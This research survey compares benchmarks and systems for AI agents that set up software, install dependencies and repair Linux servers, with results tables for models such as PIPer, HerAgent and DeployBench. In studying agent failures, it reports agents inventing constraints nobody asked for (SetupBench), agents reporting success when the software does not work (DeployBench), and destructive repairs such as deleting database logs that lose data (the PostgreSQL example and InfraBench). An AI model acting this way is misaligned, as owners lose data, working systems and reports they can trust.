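The Linux administrator account, called root, can change the owner of any file and run programs as another user. Many shared research computers don't give their users root rights, so researchers there run "rootless" containers. Ivison and colleagues use Apptainer, a container program for such computers, with its fakeroot feature. This makes an ordinary account look like root to programs inside the container, but gives it no additional rights on the host machine.

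Most installations work under fakeroot, but OpenSSH's does not. For security, OpenSSH splits into two processes, one that keeps root privileges and one that handles data from untrusted clients with almost no privileges. This split requires a real change of user, which fakeroot can't provide.

This is why the Git task is missing from the researchers' Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores. Fakeroot also prevented reliable setup or grading of the four tasks they dropped from Terminal-Bench Lite, including acl-permissions-inheritance and mlflow-register, which is named after MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning models. They excluded the five tasks for every model, so the exclusions don't favour any model. Their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores cover all 89 tasks because they ran that benchmark on Daytona, which doesn't have these restrictions.

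Excluding the Git task hardly changes an overall score. Qwen3.5-9B solved 20.5% of the 88 remaining tasks in version 2.1, and it would score between 20.3% and 21.4% with the Git task included. If that task belongs to the system administration category, however, excluding it removes a ninth of the category.

The same restrictions can affect training. Pi and colleagues recorded their training attempts in Singularity, Apptainer's predecessor, and accepted rare failures caused by fakeroot. They also kept unsuccessful attempts in the training data, so a few recordings may show a correct command failing for a reason that wouldn't exist on a normal server.

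### SetupBench

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025) starts the model on a bare Linux system, whereas most coding benchmarks provide a container with every dependency already installed. Its 93 tasks require the model to install packages, resolve version conflicts, initialise databases or configure background services. They cover seven language ecosystems (a programming language together with its package tools) and five database engines.

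A public copy of the benchmark's code repository, *Setup Bench*, lists 15 database tasks and eight background service tasks. The other 70 involve dependency conflicts or preparing a software project. The database engines are MongoDB, MySQL, PostgreSQL, Redis and SQLite. In one task per engine, the tester runs a script that alters the system before the model begins, so the model doesn't start from a clean installation.

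The tester starts an agent in the bare system and gives it a description of the problem. For all database tasks and six of the background service tasks, the tester first copies supplied files into the container. When the agent finishes, a one-line command checks whether the result works.

Arora and colleagues found that OpenHands completed 38.9% to 57.4% of project setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of local database tasks (three to eight of 15). The abstract doesn't specify which language model produced each figure, so the lower ones may not come from small models. OpenHands would probably handicap small models on these tasks, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

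The researchers describe three recurring kinds of failure:

- **Incomplete tooling.** The agent left out some of the tools that developers need to work on the project. An application might start, for example, while the program that runs its tests is missing.
- **Invented constraints.** The agent followed requirements that were not in the task. A case of this would be moving a database to another port because of a conflict that doesn't exist.
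- **Changes that did not persist.** The agent's setup worked while it was active, but a person who took over the machine afterwards could not use it.

A person following the best route would have skipped 38% to 89% of the agent's actions, which means the agent took about 1.6 to 9 times as many steps as necessary. Besides wasting time, unnecessary changes to a live server can cause new faults.

### A change that disappears with the session

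Suppose an agent has to install PostgreSQL, a common database, so that its owner can query it every morning.

1. The model unpacks PostgreSQL into the folder `/opt/pgsql` and types `psql`, the name of the query program. The shell answers "command not found" because it only searches the folders listed in a variable called `PATH`.
2. The model types `export PATH=/opt/pgsql/bin:$PATH`, which adds the missing folder. Typing `psql --version` now prints a version number.
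3. It starts the database, creates a table, reads a row back and marks the task as complete.
4. The next morning, the owner opens a new session and types `psql`. The shell again answers "command not found".

Each shell has its own copy of variables such as `PATH` and passes this copy on to the programs it starts. When the shell closes, the copy is lost. A new shell builds its variables from files such as `~/.profile`, which the model never changed. The database server is still running, so a website that connects to it over the network works as usual. The server will not start again after the next reboot, because the model started it by hand.

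Other changes also last for different lengths of time, as the table shows for an ordinary Linux server. Systemd, in the fourth row, is the program that starts services on most Linux systems.

| What the model does | Same shell | New login session | After a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types an `export` command | works | gone | gone |
| Adds the same command to `~/.profile` | works once the shell rereads the file | works | works |
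| Starts a server by hand, detached from the terminal | runs | runs | stopped |
| Tells systemd to start the server now and at every boot | runs | runs | starts again |
| Changes a kernel setting with `sysctl -w` | applies | applies | back to the saved value |

The owner can fix the problem by adding the `export` line to `~/.profile` and letting systemd start the database. A nightly backup job may still fail, because scheduled jobs usually don't read `~/.profile`. It is safest to write out the full path of each program in that job.

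Whether the model notices its mistake depends partly on the harness. Ivison and colleagues keep one shell open for the whole attempt, so the exported path works until the end and no error message appears. If a harness opened a new shell for each command, `psql` would fail at the next step, while the model could still correct the mistake.

A verifier that runs its final check in a new session would catch the missing path, but only a restart would show that the database doesn't start by itself. Most containers don't run systemd, so restarts are hard to test in them.

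An agent can avoid leftovers from earlier attempts by rebuilding everything from a script. *Terminal-World* (2026), a method for generating training environments, does this when container setup fails. It gives a model the failed commands, their errors and a note that the next attempt will run in a fresh sandbox. The model must then write the complete list of setup commands again, which runs once as a single script that stops at the first error. An agent could do the same for its own machine by first testing its setup script in a disposable container, but it would still have to test on the machine itself whether the services come back after a reboot.

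### TerminalWorld

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the *TerminalWorld* benchmark from terminal sessions that people recorded and shared on the website asciinema. They argue that experts who write benchmark tasks tend to favour difficult puzzles over everyday work. The benchmark is unrelated to the Terminal-World training environments.

The researchers started with 80,870 recordings and discarded those that were trivial, contained private data or used full-screen programs such as text editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each remaining recording into an instruction and a reference solution. An AI agent then rebuilt a suitable container and wrote a verifier. The researchers kept a task only if the verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected both an untouched container and incomplete versions of the solution. This left 1,530 tasks in 18 categories, seven of which consist mainly of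 operational work.

| Category | Tasks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| System administration | 191 | services, users, disks, kernel settings |
| Containers and orchestration | 184 | running containers, managing clusters of them |
| Environment setup | 100 | dependencies, language versions |
| Database operations | 52 | queries, migration, backup, tuning |
| Networking | 34 | network services, private tunnels, connection faults |
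| Cloud and infrastructure | 26 | creating and managing rented servers |
| Deployment and CI/CD | 14 | delivering applications automatically |

Together these categories contain 601 tasks, or 39% of the benchmark. System administration makes up 12%, compared with 10% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task has one label, based on its goal. For example, writing a script for nightly database backups counts as database work, even though the model spends most of its time scripting.

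Chu and colleagues tested eight models on 200 of the tasks, which they had checked by hand. With Terminus 2, scores ranged from 49.0% for MiniMax M2.7 to 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the eight was a small model. Ivison and colleagues list MiniMax M2.7 at 357 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest small models.

The models averaged 87.5% on environment setup but only 39.3% on debugging and testing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.3% on cloud and infrastructure and 67.9% on containers and orchestration. The 83.3% probably represents five tasks out of six, so a single task would shift it by almost 17 points.

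The researchers give no figure for system administration in their discussion, but the category seems hard. Reference solutions for system administration tasks in the checked subset average 18.1 commands, compared with 14.8 for all tasks, and success fell as solutions grew longer. Success rates reached up to 70.6% on tasks with 6 to 10 commands but stayed between 25.0% and 41.2% on tasks with more than 20.

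The 87.5% for environment setup looks much better than the SetupBench results, but the TerminalWorld tasks in this category are short, averaging 8.8 commands, and the models are newer. The harness also cut the containers off from the network, so the models could not download packages during the attempt. Missing packages and unreachable download servers, both common problems in real installations, could hardly come up in the same way.

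In 55.3% of failed attempts, the model never used a specialised tool that appears in the reference solution. This could be a greater problem for small models, which store less knowledge about rarely used programs. In 66.4% of failed attempts, the model followed a reasonable procedure but got an important detail of the result wrong. For example, one task asked for a rule to control traffic between containers in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The rule had to use the syntax of Calico, a networking add-on. The model instead used Kubernetes' own syntax, which looks similar but works differently, and the verifier rejected the rule.

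Chu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between their models' scores on TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and concluded that Terminal-Bench scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday terminal work. But the comparison mixes different setups. GPT-5.5 used the Codex harness with a very high reasoning setting on Terminal-Bench, and Terminus 2 with a medium setting on TerminalWorld. Without GPT-5.5, the correlation among the other seven models rises to about 0.57. Seven large models are too few to predict a small model's TerminalWorld score from its Terminal-Bench score.

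The benchmark also tests commands better than it tests whether a service keeps running. Its verifiers mostly inspect files, and the instructions often require the model to write its result to a file. Three of the researchers compared 150 tasks with the original recordings and judged that 14 had departed from what the person was doing. In some of these, a mock-up had replaced the real procedure.

About a tenth of the tasks run on old Linux releases whose package servers have shut down. This barely affects Terminus 2, but OpenHands has to be installed inside the container. With Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands failed to start properly in 43 of the 200 tasks, compared with seven for Terminus 2. The researchers attribute such failures mainly to the old releases.

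## Installing software projects and their dependencies

The models in the TerminalWorld tests did well on environment setup, but those tasks were short and ran without a network. Installing a real project often means downloading dozens of packages and following instructions that may be wrong. *ENVBENCH* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 63% of developers named inappropriate installation instructions as a common problem.

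Without special training, a model with 8 billion parameters almost never writes a working installation script for difficult Python projects. That training raised its success rate about sevenfold, but only to 6%. Larger models have reached much higher rates on other collections of projects when they could run commands, read the errors and try again.

### Why installations fail

Developers usually publish open-source projects on the website GitHub as repositories, which are folders of code with a record of every change. A Python repository normally includes a file that lists the packages it depends on, and an installer such as pip or Poetry downloads them. In the easiest case, one command installs the project and its dependencies.

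A project's dependency list may be incomplete. The developer may use a package already installed for another project and forget to list it. The program still runs on the developer's machine. On a machine without that package, the installer downloads everything on the list and finishes without an error, but the program stops at the line that imports the missing package.

Version conflicts arise when two packages need incompatible versions of a third. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to install fhempy, a Python extension for home automation. The package manager Poetry stopped because the exact versions the project requires conflict with each other. The agent repeated similar commands and then switched to pip, which installed other versions and caused further conflicts.

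Some projects also need system libraries, which a programming language's own installer does not provide. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which cargo, Rust's build tool, failed because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing. Running `apk add libgcc` fixed it. To find that command, a model has to identify the package that contains the file.

Installation errors often appear long after the mistakes that cause them. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent installing DataHub, which combines Java, Python and a web interface that needs the program Node. The agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node without error, but that version's newer encryption library lacks an old function that the web interface needs. The failure appeared only at the fourteenth command, so undoing the latest step would not have helped.

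### When an installation counts as successful

Eliseeva and colleagues' EnvBench benchmark contains 329 Python repositories. It runs the installation script in a container, then uses Pyright to check the code, without executing it, for imports that don't match an installed package. An installation passes if the script ends without an error and Pyright reports no missing imports. This check is fast, but it misses faults that appear only when the program runs.

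Repo2Run, a benchmark of 420 Python repositories, checks each installation with the test program pytest. According to Li and colleagues, pytest only has to collect the project's tests, which means loading the test files and listing the tests in them. Loading a file runs its import statements, so a missing library usually causes an error. Installamatic, a benchmark of 40 Python repositories, is stricter because at least one test has to pass.

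Zhou and colleagues check whether the installed software works as its documentation describes. One AI agent, the prosecutor, imports the main packages, tries commands from the project's instructions and runs its tests. It then lists every fault it attributes to the installation. A second agent, the judge, checks each reported fault with one or two commands of its own. The installation passes only if the judge rejects every reported fault.

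*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses software that researchers published with their papers. A hidden script runs a short version of an experiment from the accompanying paper and checks the output.

Suppose a project draws maps. It needs a mapping package, a system library that this package loads, and a data file that the program opens when it draws. Assuming that at least one test file imports the mapping package, the three kinds of check would give these results:

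| What is missing | Imports resolve | Tests can be collected | Software works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping package | fails | fails | fails |
| The system library | passes | fails | fails |
| The data file | passes | passes | fails |

The choice of check can change a score by more than half. Zhou and colleagues ran the setup agent from EnvBench on 100 of the benchmark's repositories. 90% of the installations passed the import check, but only 38% passed the prosecutor and judge. A small model's EnvBench score therefore probably overstates how often the software would run.

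In another respect, EnvBench understates what a model can do, because Eliseeva and colleagues removed 62 of their 391 suitable repositories that a fixed script could set up without AI. A model would probably do better on a random sample of projects. In the original tests, the best agent, which used GPT-4o and a terminal, set up 22 of the remaining 329 repositories, or 6.7%. The 90% from Zhou and colleagues is not comparable with this figure because they used a newer model and chose only repositories with tests.

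### How PIPer learned to write installation scripts

In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), a team led by JetBrains Research, trained Qwen3-8B to set up Python repositories. The resulting model, PIPer, received each project's folder structure, installation documents and package lists, along with the instructions for building the container. It had no terminal, so it had to write one complete script without seeing the result of any command.

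The team trained the model on 228 of the EnvBench repositories and reserved 96 to check whether it had merely memorised answers. They left out the other five because of technical problems.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, wrote scripts for the training repositories. The researchers kept those that ran without an error, even if some imports were still missing, and chose 2,500 at random. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce these scripts. Fully correct scripts would have been better examples, but even strong models produce few of them for these repositories.

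The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote new scripts for the same repositories and received a reward for each one. Running every script in its own container would have required a lot of computing, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 read each script and predict the outcome. It estimated whether the script would end with an error and how many missing imports Pyright would report. If $m$ is the predicted number of missing imports, the reward for a script $s$ is

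$$R(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the reply contains no script}\\ 0 & \text{if the script would end with an error}\\ \max\left(1-\dfrac{m}{100},\ 0\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A script that runs to the end but leaves seven imports missing scores 0.93 and a perfect script scores 1, but EnvBench counts only the perfect script as a success. The model therefore gained a lot by avoiding errors and only 0.01 for each further package it installed. Kovrigin and colleagues expect actually running the scripts to give a better training signal.

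They tested all models five times on the 329 repositories. None of the models could see any command output.

| Model | Set up per run, on average | Set up at least once in five runs | Scripts per run that ended with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 8 | 294 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.6 | 17 | 268 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 29 | 207 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 29 | 194 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 43 | 131 |
| PIPer, first stage only | 13.0 | 25 | 192 |
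| PIPer, second stage only | 11.8 | 19 | 205 |
| PIPer, both stages | 19 | 27 | 183 |

In this test, the average score of Qwen3 models without additional training was six times as high at 32 billion parameters as at 8 billion. Training had a slightly larger effect than this increase in size, and PIPer matched GPT-4o. Each training stage helped on its own, but neither was enough to match GPT-4o.

More than half of PIPer's scripts still ended with an error. About 127 more per run finished but left at least one import missing. Even GPT-5 set up fewer than 8% of the repositories per run, so the task is hard for any model that has to write the whole script without feedback from running it.

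Memorisation does not explain the improvement. PIPer set up an average of 5.2 of the 96 reserved repositories per run (5.4%), close to its 5.8% on the full set. The untrained model averaged 0.2, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B each averaged 4.8.

The improvement also carried over to Repo2Run. With five attempts per repository, the number of successes rose from 32 to 103 of 420, compared with 71 for Qwen3-32B. The repositories were new to the model and the success check was different, but the model again had to write a single script.

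### Terminal-Bench scores after the training

Kovrigin and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results do not support their conclusion that the training improved the model's terminal skills in general. They gave each model ten attempts at each of the 80 tasks in the benchmark's first version and counted the tasks it solved at least once.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 |
| PIPer, first stage only | 2 |
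| PIPer, second stage only | 9 |
| PIPer, both stages | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23 |

The finished model solved four tasks, while the untrained one solved eight. With numbers this small, that drop could be chance, and so could the one-task gain after the second stage alone. But a general improvement should have raised the finished model's score.

The fall may have occurred because the model learned to write a complete script in one reply, while Terminal-Bench requires it to work step by step. The researchers note that the first stage seems to cause the problem, and they leave training with feedback from a live terminal to future work.

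An unattended agent needs to react to errors, so replacing its main model with PIPer would be a mistake. The agent could instead use PIPer to write a first script and another model to repair it. At 4 bits per weight, PIPer would need about 4 GB of extra memory. Kovrigin and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Errors in GPT-4o's scripts

Before designing the reward, Kovrigin and colleagues examined the scripts that GPT-4o had written for 40 repositories. Two scripts worked, 16 ended with an error, and 22 left imports missing. Some scripts had several problems, and the table lists the most common ones.

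| Problem | Repositories, of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses packages that the project does not list | 10 | missing imports |
| The script skips optional packages for developers, such as test tools | 9 | missing imports |
| The program chooses some imports while running, so Pyright cannot match them | 5 | missing imports |
| The script contains syntax errors | 4 | error |
| Package versions conflict | 3 | error |
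| A command does not suit the container, such as installing Poetry a second time | 3 | error |
| The script installs the project in a form unsuitable for development | 3 | missing imports |
| The script mixes pip and Poetry | 2 | error |
| The script installs packages for a copy of Python that the system does not use | 2 | error |

Many of these problems would be easy to notice in a terminal, because the shell reports syntax errors immediately and an agent could run Pyright to get a list of missing packages. A model that writes a single script without running it has to anticipate these problems.

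Some of the problems would not matter to a home agent, which can do without the developers' test tools if it only needs to run a program. In the five repositories with imports that Pyright cannot match, the check itself may be wrong.

Only one script failed because of a missing system package. Such failures are probably undercounted, because Pyright does not load the packages and so cannot detect a missing library.

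About 89% of the scripts from the untrained Qwen3-8B ended with an error, compared with 59% of GPT-4o's, so syntax errors and unsuitable commands probably account for a larger share of a small model's failures.

### Repeating a failed installation

PIPer set up an average of 19 of the 329 repositories per run. If every repository had the same chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the expected number of repositories set up at least once in five attempts would be

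$$329\times\left[1-\left(1-\frac{19}{329}\right)^5\right]\approx 85.$$

PIPer's successes clustered on the same few repositories. Over five runs, it set up 27 of the 329 repositories at least once and failed every time on the other 302. It averaged 19 successes per run, or about 95 in total, so it succeeded about 70% of the time on the 27 repositories it could set up.

The larger models show the same pattern. By this calculation, Qwen3-32B should have set up about 73 repositories in five attempts and GPT-5 about 107, but they set up only 29 and 43. Retrying helps when a model has made a random mistake, but it does little when the model lacks a piece of information, such as the name of an unlisted package, because the next attempt starts without it too.

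Repeated attempts are still cheap for a small model. With five attempts, PIPer set up slightly more repositories than GPT-5 did with one, at less than a fourteenth of the cost at the prices Kovrigin and colleagues used. An agent can identify the successful script by running the import check itself, which it should do in a fresh container each time.

### Installing with feedback from the terminal

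Most newer systems let the model run commands and see the results. Li and colleagues collected figures from the developers of three earlier systems, who had each compared a single blind attempt with their full system. The success rate rose from 10.5% to 28.8% for Installamatic's agent, from 10.0% to 66.0% for ExecutionAgent, and from 22.1% to 86.0% for Repo2Run's agent, which used GPT-4o. On the same Repo2Run benchmark, PIPer reached 25% with five blind attempts. The full systems also differ in other ways, but gains this large suggest that feedback matters more than the quality of the first script.

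The table shows the main results of five works from 2026, including *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues). In the HerAgent figures, a project counts as a success if any of three attempts worked.

| Source and system | Model | Projects | Condition for success | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, SetupX | qwen3.5-plus | 100 in Python | judge finds no installation fault | 92 |
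| Chen and colleagues, EnvPilot | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 in nine languages | tests run to the end | 75.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, EnvPilot | GPT-4o-mini | the same 112 | tests run to the end | 46.4 |
| Li and colleagues, HerAgent | GPT-4o | 420 from Repo2Run | tests can be collected | 87.1 |
| Li and colleagues, HerAgent | GPT-4o-mini | 40 from Installamatic | at least one test passes | 85.0 |
| Fu and colleagues, BootstrapAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 from three benchmarks | the system's own checks pass in a clean container | 92.9 |
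| Wang and colleagues, OpenHands | GPT-5.3-Codex | 51 from research papers | hidden experiment runs | 51.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenHands | GPT-5.4-Mini | the same 51 | hidden experiment runs | 7.8 |

None of these results comes from a small model with open weights. The closest substitutes are GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-Mini, but OpenAI has not released their weights or published their sizes.

Kovrigin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini alongside Qwen3-32B, and the two did about equally well overall. Qwen3-32B scored higher on EnvBench (16.2 against 9.6) and Terminal-Bench (23 against 19), while GPT-4o-mini scored higher on Repo2Run (84 against 71). In a system like HerAgent, Qwen3-32B might therefore come close to GPT-4o-mini's results, and newer small models might exceed them. This would need to be tested, because PIPer's results show that a model can write good scripts and still handle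 a terminal badly.

HerAgent's 85.0% on the Installamatic projects is also a best-of-three figure. In the individual rounds, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 55.0%, 75.0% and 77.5% of the projects. The average, about 69%, is a better estimate of an agent's success rate with one attempt.

ExecutionAgent's results also vary between testers. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 66% on 50 repositories in its developers' tests, which allowed three attempts. When Chen and colleagues ran it once on the same repositories, it scored 18%. They also judged success differently, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

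### Returning to a working state

To avoid building on the remains of a failed installation, HerAgent divides the work into blocks, such as system packages, the programming language, the project's own packages and the test tools.

1. The model writes the whole sequence of blocks in advance, with a short check for each.
2. HerAgent runs a block and its check. If both succeed, it saves a snapshot of the container.
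3. If a block fails, the model tries to repair it. HerAgent adds a successful repair to the script, restores the last snapshot and runs the corrected block again.
4. If the cause seems to lie in an earlier block, HerAgent restores the snapshot from before that block and continues from there.
5. At the end, it runs the complete script in a clean container.

In the DataHub example, HerAgent would return to the block that installed Node. It would keep the system packages from the first block and redo only the later blocks. The model had to go back like this in only 20 cases across the four benchmarks, and 14 of those succeeded.

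HerAgent completed far more tasks when it saved its repairs to the script. Li and colleagues tested variants of it with GPT-5.4 on the 54 project setup tasks from SetupBench. The full system completed 90.7% of them, and a variant that rewrote the whole script after each failure completed 46.3%. A variant that repaired the live container without adding the repairs to the script completed only 25.9%, because the final run in a clean container lacked them. The forgotten `PATH` setting in the PostgreSQL example is the same problem.

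An agent can also use the number of repairs to decide when to give up. On Repo2Run, successful installations averaged 2.1 repairs, while failed ones averaged 7.2.

SetupX saves a snapshot before it tries a fix from its collection of earlier solutions, and restores the snapshot if the fix fails. The model can also go back several steps at once. The surrounding system was good enough that replacing qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6, a better model, left the success rate at 92% and cost about ten times as much. Zhou and colleagues did not try a much weaker model, so this doesn't show that one would do equally well.

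Both systems work in containers, which are easy to copy and restore. An agent that installs software directly on its own machine needs another way to return to an earlier state, such as a file system that supports snapshots. It also has to restart any services that the restoration interrupts, possibly including its own model server.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Many installation errors recur from one project to the next, so an agent can save time by looking up earlier fixes. EnvPilot has 667 notes that its developers distilled from recordings of earlier installations. Each note describes a problem, explains the solution and gives the command. Before installing a project, EnvPilot examines it, predicts problems and looks up the ten most relevant notes.

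Its developers compared it with SWE-agent, the harness on which they built it. The notes helped the weaker model more:

| Model | SWE-agent (%) | EnvPilot (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.1 | 46.4 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 12.5 |

Notes can supply some of the knowledge that small models lack, but GPT-4o-mini with notes still performed worse than DeepSeek-V3 without them. GPT-4o-mini had particular trouble with the long error messages from Java, C and C++ projects. Chen and colleagues report that it lost track of its instructions over the many steps these projects required.

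DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 75.0% with ten notes to 71.4% with twenty, probably because some of the extra notes were irrelevant. EnvPilot also uses a separate model with 8 billion parameters to find relevant notes, which would leave less memory for the main model on a home graphics card.

SetupX also gained from its earlier solutions, reaching 92% with them and 82% without them. The developers had removed all solutions from the 100 test repositories, so the agent couldn't look up the answers.

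BootstrapAgent saves what it has learned in a folder inside the project. The folder contains repair notes and three scripts, which install the project, diagnose problems and verify the result. Of the 212 projects, 197 passed all three scripts in a clean container. This is a weaker test than an independent one because BootstrapAgent writes its own verification command. To avoid making the command easier to pass after a failure, it compares each new version with the original plan and rejects any version that checks less.

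When Claude Code later set up the same projects with these folders, it used 25.9% fewer tokens and took 22.3% less time. A home agent could have a large cloud model create the folder once, then have a small local model use it to reinstall the project. Fu and colleagues tested the reuse with Claude Code, so it is unclear how well a small model would follow the scripts and notes.

### Stopping before the software works

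DeployBench comes closest to installing software on a real computer. The agent starts with a new virtual machine without graphics card drivers and may not use containers. It has 10 to 60 minutes per task, depending on the difficulty. Of the 51 tasks, 22 need a graphics card and 10 involve software from 2011 to 2018, which often doesn't work with current compilers and libraries.

GPT-5.4-Mini solved four tasks, none of them among the 25 in AI and machine learning, most of which need a graphics card. An agent that hosts its own model also depends on graphics card drivers, and a mistake with them could shut down the model.

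GPT-5.4 Mini scored close to Qwen3.8-27B in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench tests, so a small model that scores well there may still fail at most of these installations. The harness may partly explain the failures, because Wang and colleagues used OpenHands, and some small models do poorly with it.

Across all five models, the agent stopped on its own, before running out of time, in 102 of the 181 failed attempts. It reported success in 60 of these and partial success in another 32. GPT-5.4-Mini stopped early in 42 of its 47 failures, and its failed attempts lasted about six minutes on average.

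In successful attempts, the agents read log files or changed the command after 53% of failed commands, compared with 36% in failed attempts. After the other failed commands, they mostly waited or tried the same thing again.

Even strong models tested the wrong thing before they finished. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It wrote a small test that used an artificial model, and reported success when the test passed. The hidden script then tried to fine-tune a real language model for a few steps, as in the paper, but failed because a package for downloading such models was missing. The agent could have found the problem by running the project's own training script, which was already on the machine.

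## Diagnosing faults and restoring broken systems

A repair has four steps: noticing a fault, locating its cause, choosing a fix and confirming that the system has recovered. Most tests skip the first step because the instruction tells the agent that something is wrong. In recent tests, large models often find the cause but choose the wrong fix or stop before the repair is complete. There is much less evidence about small models.

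### A full disk in four steps

Suppose a home server runs the database PostgreSQL. Before PostgreSQL changes a table, it records the change in a write-ahead log so that it can finish interrupted work after a crash. On this server, it copies each completed log file to a backup drive and keeps the original until the copy succeeds. Then somebody unplugs the drive.

1. The agent notices the fault when a scheduled check can't connect to the database. The server's messages include "No space left on device", and the command `df` shows that the disk is full.
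2. To locate the cause, the agent measures the folders with `du` and finds that `pg_wal`, which holds the write-ahead log, takes up most of the disk. That explains why the database stopped, but not why the folder grew. Further up in the messages, the agent finds that every copy to the backup drive has failed since Tuesday.
3. A safe repair frees some space without touching the database's files, for example by deleting old package downloads. The agent then starts PostgreSQL and asks its owner to reconnect the drive. Once the copies succeed, PostgreSQL removes the log files it no longer needs.
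4. To confirm recovery, the agent writes a row and reads it back, and checks that new copies reach the backup drive and that free space is growing. It then restarts the database and checks again.

The original fault caused only downtime, but trying to fix it by emptying `pg_wal` can lose data. An agent might do this because deleting old logs is a normal way to free disk space, and these are the largest files on the disk. But PostgreSQL needs the most recent ones to restart after a crash, and won't start without them even if the disk has room. The agent might then run `pg_resetwal`, which discards the log and may get the server running, but possibly with inconsistent tables. The owner would then have to restore a backup and lose everything after Tuesday, because the agent deleted the only copies of the later log files.

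Agents make similar mistakes in tests. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent must recover data from the write-ahead log of an SQLite database. Opening the database, even just to inspect it, can make SQLite discard the log entries that the agent needs. With 13 of the 18 combinations of model and harness tested, the agent made this mistake in at least one attempt. Copying the log first would have prevented the loss.

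### Errors planted in installation instructions

The benchmark EnConda-Bench, introduced in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), scores diagnosis and repair separately. It is built from 323 repositories with working installation instructions in their README files. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro added two errors to each README while changing as little text as possible. One altered README lists Python 3.6 as supported when the project needs at least 3.8. Another gives the command `bob build` for a project that uses a different build tool. The models also recorded each error's type, a description and the correct fix.

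Some of these errors do no harm. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini turn each altered README into a script without correcting anything, and ran the script in a container. If the installation worked, they discarded the error. They didn't use a stronger model for this step because it might have corrected the errors without being asked. After further checks by GPT-4.1-mini and human reviewers, 1,230 altered READMEs remained. The researchers split and combined the errors in these READMEs to make 4,201 versions with 9,471 errors in total. Most versions contain one or two errors.

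An agent receives a README and the project's folder structure. It has to submit a list of errors with suggested fixes, and a script that installs the project. Kuang and colleagues score four things:

- They compare the reported error types with the planted ones. Precision $P$ is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, recall $R$ is the share of planted errors that the agent reports, and the score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
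- GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the agent described each error correctly.
- GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether the suggested fix would work.
- The agent's script runs in a container, where it has to build the environment and the project's tests have to run correctly.

The first score penalises wrong guesses. Without a harness, GPT-4.1 reported 90.6% of the planted error types, but only 33.4% of its reports were right, so its $F_1$ was 48.8%.

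The table shows results for two of the four models tested. Repo2Run's agent returns to the last stable state when a command fails.

| Harness | Model | Error type, $F_1$ (%) | Correct description (%) | Correct fix (%) | Working installation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.8 | 45.1 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| None | DeepSeek-V3 | 44.2 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.1 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 10.6 |
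| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 33.8 | 9.1 |
| Repo2Run | Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 22.9 |
| Repo2Run | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 41.2 | 16.2 |

With OpenHands, Claude described over half of the errors correctly but suggested a correct fix for only about a third. Repo2Run, using the same model, reduced this gap from 18 points to 5, so much of the gap is due to the harness.

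The rate of working installations is lower than the rate of correct fixes partly because a README has 2.25 errors on average, and one remaining error can stop the whole installation. If an agent fixes each error with a probability of 47.3%, independently of the others, it would fix both errors in a two-error README about 22% of the time. Kuang and colleagues also found that some agents suggested the right fix but left it out of the script, or added new errors while editing.

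None of the four models tested was small. DeepSeek-V3 is the only one with published weights, and it is far too large for a home graphics card. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the gap between describing an error and fixing it also appears in tests of newer models.

EnConda-Bench also leaves out parts of a real repair. The prompt makes errors easier to notice by telling the agent to look for them and listing the possible types. The container works at the start, and only the setup instructions are wrong. If a machine broke after an upgrade, an agent would have to find a fault that isn't in any written instructions.

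### Environments broken on purpose

In *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent damages a working environment and another has to restore it.

1. The researchers install a Python project in a container where all its tests pass.
2. A language model selects some of these tests and writes an instruction to make them fail by damaging the environment.
3. An agent has about 15 minutes to carry out the instruction. If all the selected tests still pass afterwards, the researchers discard the attempt.
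4. The agent summarises the damage in a Dockerfile, which can recreate the same fault in any number of containers.
5. A language model writes a description of the problem from the failed tests, sometimes with a hint. A second agent receives the description and the broken container, and has to make the tests pass again.

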